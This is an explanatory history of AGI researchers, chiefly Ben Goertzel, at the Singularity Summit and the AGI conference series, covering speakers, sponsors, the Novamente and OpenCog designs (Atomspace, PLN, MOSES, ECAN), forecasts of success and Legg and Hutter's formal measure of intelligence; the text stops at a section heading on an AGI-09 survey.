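# Ben Goertzel and other AGI researchers at the Singularity Summit

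## The Singularity Summit, the AGI conferences and who spoke at both

The Singularity Summit was a public conference on artificial intelligence and the future of technology, held yearly from 2006 to 2012. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian nonprofit, organised it. The institute's best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, warned that advanced AI could end humanity. Ben Goertzel, an American researcher trying to build advanced AI, spoke at four of the seven Summits. He also helped found a separate series of research conferences on artificial general intelligence, and many of the same people appeared at both.

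The Summit was named after the Singularity, a period of very fast change that some people expect once AI exceeds human intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was its most prominent advocate. In the press release that Yudkowsky (2006) posted as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be mistaken for a human in conversation. In the same release, Todd Davies of Stanford was less enthusiastic, noting that some people were working to hasten the Singularity while others thought it unlikely or dangerous.

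Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can handle a wide range of problems and apply what it learns from one kind to another, at about the human level or above. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and security. It caught on later, after Shane Legg suggested it to Goertzel as the title for a collection of papers. Friendly AI is the Singularity Institute's term for advanced AI whose design ensures that its goals stay good for people.

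### The Summit and its AGI builders

The Institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and still keeps an index of the talks. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists the Summit's founders as the Institute, Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. The first Summit was a free one-day event on 13 May 2006. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program hosted it, and the Institute was one of six co-sponsors.

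A year later the Institute was running the event itself and selling tickets. *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007) advertised two days at the Palace of Fine Arts for $50, including lunches. Tyler Emerson, then the Institute's executive director, kept the price low to fill the hall. The Summit moved to San Jose in 2008, then alternated between New York (2009 and 2011) and San Francisco (2010 and 2012). According to MIRI, it usually had an audience of more than 800 and about 25 speakers.

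Most of those speakers had nothing to do with building AGI. The 2010 programme had the magician and sceptic James Randi on scientific consensus, and a talk about a mouse that regenerates its tissues. AGI builders, meaning researchers or founders whose stated aim was to build AGI, were a minority every year. MIRI's index has these talks by them:

| Year | Speaker | Talk |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Ben Goertzel | Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try |
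| 2007 | Peter Voss | Increased intelligence, improved life |
| 2007 | Sam Adams | Superstition and Forgetfulness – Two Essentials for Artificial General Intelligence |
| 2007 | Barney Pell | Pathways to Advanced General Intelligence: Architecture, Development, and Funding |
| 2007 | Stephen Omohundro | The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence |
| 2008 | Ben Goertzel | OpenCog – an open source AGI project |
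| 2008 | Eric Baum | AI and the problem of understanding |
| 2009 | Ben Goertzel | Pathways to beneficial artificial general intelligence |
| 2009 | Itamar Arel | Technological convergence leading to artificial general intelligence |
| 2009 | Marcus Hutter | Foundations of intelligent agents |
| 2009 | Jürgen Schmidhuber | Compression progress: The algorithmic principle behind curiosity and creativity |
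| 2010 | Ben Goertzel | AI against aging |
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis | Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI |
| 2010 | Shane Legg | Universal measures of intelligence |
| 2011 | Dileep George and Scott Brown | From planes to brains: building AI the Wright way |

Pell is a borderline case, since his company, Powerset, was making a search engine. Adams, an IBM engineer, gave the talk on superstition and forgetfulness, although a widely copied forum list credits it to the ethicist Wendell Wallach, who spoke the same year on "The Road to Singularity". Apart from the Institute's own people, no AGI builder spoke in 2006 or 2012, unless one counts Kurzweil, whose 2012 talk was "How to Create a Mind".

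### Goertzel's posts at the Singularity Institute

In the 2007 press release, Emerson introduced Goertzel as the Institute's director of research and the founder of Novamente, the company where he was developing his own AGI design. In 2008 the Institute and Novamente provided the seed funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. The Institute made a grant and Novamente donated code and designs dating from 2001 to 2007, according to Timelines' volunteer-written *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Google's Summer of Code programme funded eleven interns to work on the project that summer.

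Goertzel's job was smaller than his research title suggests. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) recalled that he "never actually directed any research there apart from OpenCog". Other people directed the rest, which he was happy with, and occasional discussions about working in a more unified way came to nothing. He remembered taking the title while the Institute was helping to fund OpenCog, but Emerson was already using it for him in August 2007, some months before the usual start date for OpenCog. Either the arrangement began before that date or Goertzel conflated two events. In both cases, he already held an Institute post when he gave his first Summit talk.

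Emerson left in early 2009 and Michael Vassar took over. Goertzel wrote that OpenCog's relationship with the Institute then "diminished substantially." The Institute decided that the project no longer fell within its focus, and after some delay he gave up the title, in 2010 according to the chronology. He stayed on as an adviser. The parting looks amicable, since the Institute under Vassar had him speak at the Summit in 2009 and 2010. In 2010 he also sat on a panel with Yudkowsky and Legg about narrow and general intelligence. Goertzel praised the Institute for inviting speakers whose views diverged strongly from its own, in the same post where he rejected its main argument about AI risk.

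### From Bethesda to Oxford

The AGI conferences grew out of a workshop held in Bethesda, Maryland, on 20 and 21 May 2006, a week after the first Summit. The Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute ran the workshop, and Goertzel helped to organise it. In *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, LaBlogga (2006) made much the same criticisms of both meetings, writing that people thought alone, lacked a common vocabulary (especially the Singularity group) and preferred theory to action. LaBlogga recommended regular workshops, a technology roadmap and open-source collaboration. The AGI researchers had all three within about three years, though probably not as a result of the post.

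Goertzel (2007), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, invited papers for the first full conference, AGI-08, at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008. The call for papers opened with a short history of AI, which the organisers of later conferences reused with little change. According to this history, researchers set out to build thinking machines, found this very difficult and turned to narrow AI, but more and more researchers now wanted to return to the original goal. The organisers particularly wanted projects with a coherent theory of intelligence as a whole, a concrete engineering plan and some existing results. Stan Franklin of Memphis chaired the conference, and Goertzel and Pei Wang of Temple University co-chaired the committee that chose the papers. The AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Papers* lists 32 full-length papers, nine position statements and nine workshop papers.

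AGI-09 followed in Arlington, Virginia, from 6 to 9 March 2009. Goertzel, Hitzler and Hutter (2009), in *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, reported 67 submissions, substantially more than the year before. The conference accepted 33 (49%) as full papers and 13 more as position papers. Schmidhuber, of the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Switzerland, gave the keynote, "The New AI". Attendees also filled in a survey about the prospects of AGI.

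The third conference was held in Lugano in March 2010, with a keynote by Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. AGI-11 met at Google's headquarters in Mountain View in August 2011. It was the largest so far, with more than 200 registrations according to the AGI Conference's *Announcement* (2011), and it was also more selective. The AGI Conference's *Accepted Papers* (2011) reports that reviewers accepted only 27% of over 100 submissions as full papers. AGI-12 met at St Anne's College, Oxford, from 8 to 11 December 2012, and overlapped with a sister conference on the impacts and risks of AGI.

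### The people and sponsors in common

Several people took part in both series. The AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Conference* lists Adams, Baum and Omohundro as session chairs in Memphis. J. Storrs Hall and Randal Koene also chaired sessions there. Hall had spoken at the 2007 Summit on revising Asimov's laws of robotics, and Koene would argue for whole brain emulation (copying a particular brain into software) at the 2009 Summit. Omohundro also contributed "The Basic AI Drives" to the AGI-08 workshop, half a year after his Summit talk on self-improving AI.

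Arel, Hutter and Schmidhuber spoke at the New York Summit in October 2009. At AGI-09, seven months earlier, Schmidhuber gave a keynote, Hutter co-edited the proceedings, and Arel gave a tutorial on reinforcement learning, according to the AGI Conference's *Conference Schedule*. At AGI-10 in Lugano the next spring, Hutter taught a tutorial on his mathematical theory of intelligence, and Legg chaired a session five months before his own Summit talk. The AGI Conference's *AGI-10 Press Release* also lists a workshop talk on models of the Singularity by Anders Sandberg, who had spoken at the 2009 Summit.

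The Institute's researchers also went to the AGI conferences. Anna Salamon, who gave two talks at the 2009 Summit, spoke at AGI-11 on whether whole brain emulation could help to build safe AGI. MIRI credits her with a second AGI-11 talk, on risk-averse preferences as a safety technique, but the AGI Conference's *Schedule* (2011) lists Carl Shulman as the speaker. Yudkowsky presented a poster at the same conference, "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures". In the early years the organisers put most of the discussion of AGI's dangers into workshops before or after the main sessions. By AGI-12, in Oxford, those dangers were a keynote topic. According to PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a speaker at the first Summit, lectured on "The Superintelligence Control Problem". The roboticist David Hanson,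 who spoke at the 2010 Summit, gave another keynote, on growing friendly AGI through lovable characters.

The Summit and the AGI conferences overlapped far less in funding than in people, and the main financial link was Kurzweil. His website KurzweilAI.net co-sponsored the first Summit and later paid for prizes at AGI-10 and AGI-11, and Kurzweil was also the $2,000 sponsor of AGI-09. Going by the published rates, AGI-09's six sponsors gave about $16,000 in total, including $1,000 from Novamente. Klein's *CFP* (2007) lists the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (the field's main scholarly society), the University of Memphis and Novamente among the sponsors of AGI-08, but not the Singularity Institute. In 2012 the Institute did fund a $1,000 prize for the best paper on AGI safety at the two Oxford meetings, which the Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence*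 advertised to people attending either meeting.

### Invited talks and refereed papers

The Institute invited speakers to address a paying public at the Summit. Most contributors to the AGI conferences had to submit a paper, which was published in a volume if anonymous reviewers accepted it. Outsiders could also attend these conferences, but at prices meant for researchers. The AGI Conference's *Registration* lists a regular fee of $600 for AGI-10, twelve times the price of a ticket to the 2007 Summit. Attendance was also limited, with Goertzel announcing a cap of 150 people for AGI-09.

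The proceedings are therefore a better source than the Summit talks for judging the designs. David Hart and Goertzel had a paper on OpenCog's software framework in the AGI-08 workshop, seven months before Goertzel presented the project at the Summit in San Jose. The refereeing is limited evidence of quality, however, because the field was small and was reviewing its own work. Goertzel co-chaired the AGI-08 programme committee and is named as an author on three of the 32 full papers. Acceptance meant that colleagues with similar aims found a paper worth discussing, not that they had shown its design would produce general intelligence. The keynotes and many of the tutorials were by invitation, as at the Summit.

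### After 2012

On 6 December 2012, two days before AGI-12 opened in Oxford, Singularity University announced that it had acquired the Summit. According to Timelines, the University was a separate organisation, co-founded by Kurzweil, and did not continue the Summit in its old form. The Institute took its new name the following month, then cut back public outreach and concentrated on mathematical research into Friendly AI.

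The AGI conferences continued. Their organisers had set up a nonprofit, the AGI Society, in September 2011. The AGI Society's *Governance* lists Goertzel as chair of both the board and the conferences' steering committee. Hutter also sits on the board. The AGI Society's *Events* announced AGI-26, the nineteenth conference, for 27 to 30 July 2026 in San Francisco, with Goertzel among the speakers. Two other announced speakers, the physicist Neil Gershenfeld and the psychologist Gary Marcus, had spoken at the Summits of 2008 and 2009.

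## How Novamente and OpenCog were meant to work

Goertzel's talks at the Summit described what his AI might do, and his technical papers explained how. The papers cover two systems, the Novamente Cognition Engine and OpenCog, which took most of its main ideas from Novamente.

### The four talks

In 2007 Goertzel proposed raising an AI in a virtual world. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported that Goertzel wanted to release AI-controlled babies or pets into Second Life, an online world where people meet through animated figures. Residents would play with them and teach them. According to UgoTrade's *Artificial General Intelligence in Second Life* (2007), Goertzel's example of narrow AI was the chess computer Deep Blue. UgoTrade and MIRI's index give the talk different titles.

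The 2008 talk was about OpenCog. MIRI has a recording of it but no transcript. A year earlier, Goertzel was still undecided about the project, and told UgoTrade that if it went ahead he would almost certainly release the code for representing knowledge and some of the learning methods.

Goertzel's 2009 talk was subtitled "Virtual Pets, Robot Children, Artificial Bioscientists, and Beyond". A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal of technology and society, covered it live. Goertzel described several kinds of memory, such as memory for facts, events and skills, and argued that an AGI needs all of them in one knowledge base. He showed a Second Life scene about ambiguous language, in which two women, both controlled by Brazilian programmers, played with a dog. He then discussed AI programs that had made useful findings in scientific data, and ended by asking for money and C++ programmers.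 Khan (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, admitted that much of the talk was lost on him because he had never tried Second Life.

The 2010 talk "AI against aging" was about applying AI to fruit flies bred for long life. MIRI has only a recording of this talk, too. Goertzel had a professional interest in the subject. Dambrot (2011), in *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, introduced him as chief technology officer of the biopharmaceutical firm Genescient.

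### Atomspace, the shared memory

Each system keeps its knowledge in a shared store called the Atomspace. In *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, Goertzel described it as a network of nodes and links, both of which he called Atoms. A node can stand for something the system has just perceived, a particular table, an action or a general concept. Most nodes don't correspond to any English word. Links record how things are related, for example that gulls are a kind of bird, or merely that two Atoms have often been useful at the same time.

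Each Atom has a truth value and an attention value. The simplest truth value consists of a probability, or "strength", and a measure of how much evidence supports it. The attention value consists of the Atom's current and long-term importance. The system stores skills as small programs rather than as Atoms, but it can convert between the two.

Separate processes, called MindAgents, take turns working on a shared store of Atoms. A MindAgent reads some Atoms, computes something and writes the result back as new Atoms or new values. Any other MindAgent can then use the result, regardless of how it was computed. Goertzel thought the MindAgents had to be designed from the start to work together, and that projects connecting the best available components from different research teams were unlikely to succeed.

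### Probabilistic logic networks (PLN)

PLN is the reasoning component. It takes links with truth values as premises, applies a rule and adds a new link with its own truth value. The standard account is the book *Probabilistic Logic Networks* (2008), by Goertzel and colleagues. In one of its examples, PLN infers that gulls fly from the premises that gulls are birds and that birds fly. The premises can come from different observations, so the gulls identified as birds need not be among the birds seen flying.

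The conclusion can only be an estimate. Suppose that B contains two things, x1 and x2, and A contains x1 and x3. If C also contains x1 and x3, then all of A lies in C. If C contains x2 and x4 instead, none of A does. In both cases half of A lies in B and half of B lies in C, so the premises alone cannot settle the matter. PLN's deduction rule gives the average over all the cases that fit what the system knows:

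s_AC = s_AB·s_BC + (1 − s_AB)(s_C − s_B·s_BC)/(1 − s_B)

Here s_AB is the share of A's that are B's, and s_BC and s_AC work the same way. The terms s_B and s_C are the shares of everything under consideration that are B's and C's. In this example, s_AB = 0.8, s_BC = 0.9, s_B = 0.3 and s_C = 0.5.

Of the A's, 80% are B's, and 90% of B's are C's, which contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to the estimate. The rule then estimates how many of the remaining 20% of A's, which lie outside B, are C's. B's make up 0.3 of everything and C's make up 0.5. Of the C's, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 lies inside B, leaving 0.23 outside, so C's make up about 33% of the 0.7 that lies outside B. Applying that rate to the remaining A's adds 0.2 × 0.33, or about 0.07, for a total of about 0.79. The example is possible only if A makes up at most 0.375 of everything, because otherwise 80% of A would not fit inside B.

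The formula matches the book's main statement of the rule and the theorem that follows it. A restatement between the two has s_C·s_BC instead of s_B·s_BC, which is evidently a misprint and would lower the answer to 0.73.

The rule assumes that A and C are independent, both inside B and outside it, so learning that a B is also an A does not change its chance of being a C. Penguins are a counterexample. All penguins are birds, so s_AB is 1 and the formula gives penguins the same chance of flying as birds in general. The book says the rule will unavoidably be inaccurate where the system does not know about such a connection. It also derives the formula without assuming independence outright, by averaging over all the sets that fit the given numbers. However, that derivation treats every such set as equally likely, which is also a strong assumption.

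In *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, Goertzel (2024) called the independence assumption crude, though he thought other probabilistic methods made similar or worse ones. He also gave an alternative formula that treats concepts as round regions in a space of features and does not use s_B or s_C. With the numbers above, it gives 0.72. The difference of 0.07 between the two results comes entirely from the choice of assumption, and a system that chains many such steps could accumulate large errors. PLN tries to limit their effect by lowering the weight of evidence for a conclusion when its premises are uncertain.

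### Evolutionary program learning (MOSES)

MOSES (meta-optimizing semantic evolutionary search) learns skills. Moshe Looks designed it for his doctoral thesis at Washington University. It takes a way of scoring programs, such as how closely a program's output matches a set of examples, and produces a short program that scores well.

In between, MOSES runs a kind of artificial evolution. It keeps a collection of fairly good programs, each a tree of instructions. According to *metta moses*, the documentation of a recent version, MOSES picks one program as a model, makes random changes to it and scores the results. The best variants join the collection and the cycle starts again. MOSES also uses statistics about the programs it has already scored to guide the next changes.

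Searching for a program is hard because a small change to a program can break it or have no effect. A person can make the search easier by working out a suitable way of writing programs for each new problem. In *Competent Program Evolution*, Looks (2006) set out to automate that work and reported experiments in which MOSES handled larger problems and practical applications.

### Economic attention networks (ECAN)

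A large Atomspace contains far more Atoms than a computer can process at once. ECAN determines which ones get processor time and which ones stay in memory. Ikle, Pitt and colleagues presented the method at AGI-09 in *Economic Attention Networks*. Joel Pitt gave the Singularity Institute as his affiliation, so the Summit's host contributed directly to this part of the design.

ECAN treats importance as money. There are two currencies, short-term importance for processor time and long-term importance for a place in memory. The total amount of each stays fixed unless the system deliberately changes the supply. When a MindAgent finds an Atom useful, it sends the Atom a stimulus, and the Atom earns wages from a central bank. Important Atoms also pay rent:

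new importance = old importance − rent + wages

Rent is zero for Atoms whose short-term importance is below a twentieth of the recent maximum, and rises slowly with importance above that level. Atoms then pass some of their importance to others that have tended to be important at the same time, so a thought about a ball can draw attention to the person who usually throws it. The Atoms with the most short-term importance form the "attentional focus". The system forgets a fixed percentage of the links with the least long-term importance.

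Ikle and colleagues proved that the values settle down with suitable settings. They also tested ECAN as a memory by storing patterns and trying to retrieve them from noisy versions. They called its performance acceptable but left most of the results for a later publication. Goertzel's design needed ECAN to choose the right premises for a long chain of reasoning, which is much harder than recalling patterns.

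### Cognitive synergy and the virtual dog

Nason (2007), in *Ben Goertzel*, recorded Goertzel's argument for combining these methods. Goertzel thought that PLN, MOSES and ECAN could each, in principle, produce a thinking machine alone. In practice, the number of combinations to search grows exponentially as problems become more complex, and no realistic computer could keep up. His solution, which he called cognitive synergy, was to let each method pass subproblems to the others.

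*An Integrative Methodology for Teaching Embodied Non-Linguistic Agents* (2008), a paper from AGI-08, proposed teaching virtual animals through imitation, reward and correction. To teach a virtual dog to fetch, for example, its owner might first demonstrate by picking up a stick and carrying it back. The Atomspace would record the event, and ECAN would raise the importance of the stick and the owner while the importance of the nearby trees fell.

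MOSES would then try out small programs, such as "go to the nearest object, pick it up, go to the owner", and score each one by how closely it resembled the demonstration and by the owner's rewards. After a while it might stall. If the owner has only thrown a stick and a ball, a program that fetches only those two objects scores as well as one that fetches anything she throws. If she then throws a frisbee, trying every program would take many more throws, and she may lose patience.

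PLN can help MOSES choose between programs without another trial. Suppose the Atomspace already contains the links "a frisbee is a toy" and "the owner usually rewards the dog for bringing her toys". PLN's deduction rule estimates how likely a frisbee is to earn a reward, and MOSES can use that estimate to favour the more general program. Almost anything in memory could serve as a premise, so PLN also faces too many combinations, and ECAN restricts it to Atoms that are currently important. The finished program goes into memory, where it can be a starting point for the next trick.

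*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), an outside analysis, describes the same exchange in general terms. When MOSES cannot reach a confident answer, it turns to PLN and the system's store of facts. This may not save work, because PLN may need as long to find the useful deduction as MOSES would need to test the remaining programs. Goertzel later made saving work a condition of synergy in his theory. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) expresses this condition as an inequality in which, roughly, translating a problem for another method, solving it there and translating the answer back must take less work than continuing with the first method alone. He had first defined synergy precisely in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), ten years after his first Summit talk, but that paper left a detailed application to his own system for a future paper.

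### Why a virtual world

Goertzel saw virtual worlds mainly as a way of finding teachers. A laboratory has a few researchers, whereas Second Life might supply millions of people who would train a virtual pet for fun. He compared this to Google, which had become useful by exploiting the links people put on their web pages. Virtual bodies were also much cheaper than robots, and according to IEET's *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008), a summary of the 2007 talk, they spared developers constant trouble with physical sensors and motors. A virtual pet could still perceive, act, talk and interact with people in one setting.

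Novamente also had a business reason to make virtual pets, which it could sell while working on AGI. It had supported itself with consulting until 2006, and Goertzel told Nason that a small software firm does better in a narrow market.

The plan also relied on a large assumption about learning. Goertzel ultimately wanted to build an artificial scientist, and in *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting* he proposed that science needs no mental mechanisms beyond those required to hunt for Easter eggs with other people in a flexible, socially aware way. A pet that mastered such games would then be most of the way to being a scientist, but if science needs something more, even a very good pet would be weak evidence of progress.

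Goertzel became less confident about virtual worlds. In 2007 he had a "strong feeling" that their simplicity would not limit the AI. By 2010 he and his colleagues were unsure whether such worlds were rich enough, and they were also using their software to control a small humanoid robot. In 2011 he told Dambrot that even good simulators left out things like burning paper, baking, and slippery dirt on a kitchen floor. The robots cost $15,000 each and tended to fall over. His laboratory in China therefore kept them in a fenced area with a few toys they could pick up, which removed much of the variety that had made the real world attractive.

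### What the virtual pets could do

The early Novamente system learned to play fetch and tag in a simulated world, and to find objects and recognise them by name. Goertzel acknowledged that the full design was unfinished and that the system could not yet do the more social kinds of Easter egg hunt.

The blogger for The New Atlantis was not impressed by what Goertzel showed in 2009. The blogger called ambiguous language "A.I. 101", a problem researchers had been trying to solve since the field began, and was still waiting to hear of new progress. The blogger considered the scientific findings important, but said they came from running learning algorithms on data sets, which was "old news", and that successes of this kind had led AI researchers to give up their loftier aims.

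Goertzel does not seem to have replied directly. The closest thing to a reply is *A General Intelligence Oriented Architecture for Embodied Natural Language Processing*, a paper from AGI-10, five months later. In it, Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues described the PetBrain, the part of OpenCog that controlled a virtual dog. If someone told the dog, "From here I can see a tree and a ball. Grab it," a standard method from 1978 for working out what "it" means would try the tree first. The PetBrain ruled out the tree because the dog could not grab it, and chose the ball. The dog could also answer simple questions, such as what was next to the tree.

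The paper partly supports the complaint. Goertzel and colleagues acknowledged that question answering had a long history in AI, and said their work was new mainly because it connected this to a complete design for controlling an agent. This claim is reasonable, since the dog used what it perceived to interpret a sentence. But much of the translation between English and Atoms relied on hand-written rules, which they called a stopgap. The dog also answered "no" to any yes-or-no question when it found no match in memory, so "no" might only mean that it had never seen the thing in question.

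The dog did not yet use PLN or ECAN. It could say which ball was Bob's only if someone had told it or it had overheard the answer. It would need PLN to infer the owner from other things it knew. Because two of the three main methods were missing, the demonstration could not test cognitive synergy. Goertzel and colleagues described the PetBrain as an interesting "proto-AGI" system, well short of the general intelligence of a human or an animal.

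Goertzel's own history supports the blogger on data mining. He listed it among the consulting jobs that had paid Novamente's bills, and told Nason that virtual agents suited his AGI goals better. The useful scientific results and the AGI research were largely separate, even though he presented them in one talk as steps on the same path.

### OpenCog Hyperon

Goertzel and his colleagues later redesigned the system as OpenCog Hyperon. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) presents it as a design broad enough to reach human-level AGI and go beyond it, by learning both on its own and from human teachers. The paper also argues that simpler designs, including the large language models of the time and anything centred on them, will not reach human-level AGI.

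The plan for Hyperon still includes the old components. Programs in its own language, MeTTa, are stored as Atoms, so the system can examine and change them like any other knowledge. Developers have been rewriting the earlier methods in MeTTa. iCog Labs' *metta-attention* is a new version of ECAN with the same two currencies, and *metta moses* is a new version of MOSES.

PLN was still changing in December 2024, when Goertzel wrote that its meaning was being given a new mathematical basis for Hyperon. His paper compared PLN with NARS, a rival logic by Pei Wang, his co-chair at AGI-08, which does not use figures such as s_B and s_C. Its main finding was that when those figures are very uncertain, single steps of reasoning in the two systems often give similar results for strength multiplied by confidence, although they can differ on each number separately. This helps explain how the two logics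 are related, but it comes from comparing formulas, not from running Hyperon on a task. It remains unclear whether, by 2025 or 2026, Hyperon's methods had been shown to rescue each other as Goertzel described to Nason in 2007.

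## The other AGI builders, and how soon they all expected success

At the time of the Summits, Goertzel talked of success within ten years, but he was still revising parts of his design in 2024. The other AGI builders who spoke there had quite different plans, and at least one of them expected to succeed sooner than Goertzel did.

### Goertzel's countdown to 2016

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and for the 2007 Summit he cut the figure to nine. In 2009, according to the blogger for The New Atlantis, he told the audience that he had just seven years left. All three figures give a date of 2016. A later essay by Goertzel dates the first talk inconsistently, but the blogger reports that he placed it in 2006.

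Goertzel made the forecast on the condition that "we really, really try", by which he meant large, concerted funding. In a talk that the transhumanist organisation Terasem published in early 2007, Goertzel (2007) said that no such effort existed yet. With one, he thought computer science could quite possibly produce powerful AGI by 2020, a date he called "not quite out of a hat". He said it might take only five years if Novamente got enough money and everything went right. Novamente was then about 40% built and had three people working on it full time. He guessed that copying the brain would take until about 2040, because nobody understood its higher functions well enough.

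Kurzweil's dates were later and were based on trends in computing. He expected human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. Goertzel thought it was much easier to predict what would happen than when, and that the date depended largely on effort.

To support this, he told a story about the mathematician George Dantzig. As a student at Berkeley in 1939, Dantzig arrived late for a statistics class and copied two problems from the blackboard, thinking they were homework. He found them a little harder than usual and handed in his solutions some days later, unaware that both were well-known unsolved problems. Goertzel suggested that AI researchers might also get further if they stopped assuming their problem was out of reach.

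Low expectations can hold people back, but the story gives no reason to think that AGI is as tractable as Dantzig's two problems. AI researchers had been overconfident before. In 1955 the organisers of the field's founding workshop thought that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer.

The countdown was also inconsistent. If AGI would take ten years once serious funding arrived, the estimate should have stayed at ten years until then. But Goertzel's estimate had fallen by a year each year, even though he was still asking for money at the end of his 2009 talk.

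### Raising a child or borrowing from the brain

Sam Adams of IBM also wanted to raise an AI like a child. His project, Joshua Blue, aimed for the abilities of a three-year-old. Adams called this goal the "Toddler Turing Test" (Orban, 2007, *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007*). He argued that the only known way to human-level intelligence is the one people take.

The "superstition" in the title of Adams's talk was a belief that comes before understanding. Corwin (2007), in *More on the Singularity Summit 2007*, illustrated it with a man who presses a button just as a light comes on. He can't know whether the button caused it, but his brain stores the coincidence anyway, which gives him a guess to test by pressing the button again. Most coincidences mean nothing, so a mind that stores them must also forget aggressively. Adams took this idea from child development, in which the brain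 breaks many connections between neurons as well as forming new ones. Corwin added that an AI would need a way to criticise its superstitions, or it might believe in quack medicine.

IBM had put Joshua Blue on hold by the time of the talk. Adams wanted better models, more realistic virtual worlds and faster hardware, and said he would rather wait for the hardware even with full funding. If Adams was right, the money Goertzel was asking for would not have been enough. Neither Corwin nor Orban reported a date by which Adams expected success.

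Barney Pell of Powerset said AGI lacked funding because it is hard and companies do better out of small improvements to specialised products. He expected this to change once AGI became essential to a product, because sales would then pay for more research. His marker of progress was a machine that could do the jobs usually given to high school students. He said most AI researchers agreed that such a machine would probably exist within 100 years.

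Peter Voss, the founder of Adaptive A.I., was far more optimistic. Bailey heard him say at the same Summit that AIs would arrive "almost certainly in less than 10 years" and quite likely in less than five. In Bailey's account, Voss talked mainly about the benefits, such as the equivalent of 100,000 scientists working on ageing around the clock, and gave no argument for the date.

Itamar Arel of the University of Tennessee did offer a design. The New Atlantis blog (2009) described a system that imitated the cortex, the brain's outer layer, without simulating it in detail. It worked on many things in parallel, found regularities in what it sensed and discarded the rest. Arel asked the audience who expected AGI within ten years. About a fifth raised their hands, and he was surprised there were so few.

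Arel's main evidence was a program that had learned from examples to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. The blogger replied that programs had been correcting themselves after right and wrong answers since the 1960s, and that this had little to do with the rewards and goals Arel had just been discussing. The objection seems fair, because sorting faces into two groups is a narrow task, and Arel needed some reason to think the same method would extend to planning or language within a decade.

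Demis Hassabis, a British neuroscientist and former games designer, took a middle position in 2010 on how closely AI should follow the brain. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's article for the magazine 1843, gives the fullest account of his talk. Hassabis rejected programs made of hand-written rules because he thought the mind was too subtle to describe that way. He also rejected copying the brain's wiring, which he compared to trying to understand Microsoft Excel by examining a computer's transistors. He thought researchers should instead look for the general methods the brain uses to process information. One of his examples was replay during sleep, in which the brain goes over past experiences and draws general principles from them.

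In The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), an interview published two days before the talk, Hassabis said he most wanted to solve the problem of getting from perceptions, such as an image, to abstract ideas, such as what a city is or how heavy something looks. He said no good algorithm could do this. He thought AGI built by emulating the brain's wiring was at least 50 years away. Goertzel had also ruled out waiting for a full map of the brain, but he thought neuroscientists knew too little about thinking to guide a design. Hassabis believed brain scans and recordings from single cells were starting to change that.

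### Legg's measure of intelligence

None of these builders had an agreed way to tell how close they were. Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had studied under Marcus Hutter, spoke at the 2010 Summit about measuring intelligence in any kind of machine. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had collected informal definitions of human intelligence, extracted what they had in common and turned it into mathematics. Their formula gives an agent π a single score:

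Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could describe. An environment might be a maze, a game or a stream of numbers to predict. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Suppose one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 10, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns the full reward in the simpler one and nothing in the other scores 0.125, while an agent with the opposite results scores about 0.001. This weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. An agent gets a high score only by doing well in many environments, including the simple ones.

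The formula is closely related to Hutter's theory of an ideal agent, AIXI. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It therefore does as well as possible on Legg and Hutter's measure, but no real computer could run it. K is not computable either, so nobody can work out an exact score. No transcript of Hutter's Summit talk seems to exist.

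In his announcement for a London talk, *Machine super intelligence* (2009), Legg suggested that builders should care about theory because people with a clearer idea of their destination might have better ideas about how to reach it. By the 2010 Summit he had a practical version of the theory, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), an attendee's blog post, called his talk on it the most interesting of the event. Legg had run an approximation of AIXI on more than 1,000 environments, and had done much of the work in the week before the talk.

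The blogger's main doubt was that the environments, which Legg said would take a 50-page paper to specify, might favour the program Legg was testing. Legg trusted them because different subsets gave roughly similar results, and because a person who tried a few found some easy, some very hard and some incomprehensible. This is reassuring about the range of difficulty, but the subsets could all share the same bias.

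The theory had a similar problem. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so changing the language can make a favoured environment look simple. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the measure is unbiased only if this choice is restricted. He also proved a "no free lunch" result for a finite version, a kind of theorem in which every agent does equally well on average when all possible problems count equally.

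### The survey at AGI-09

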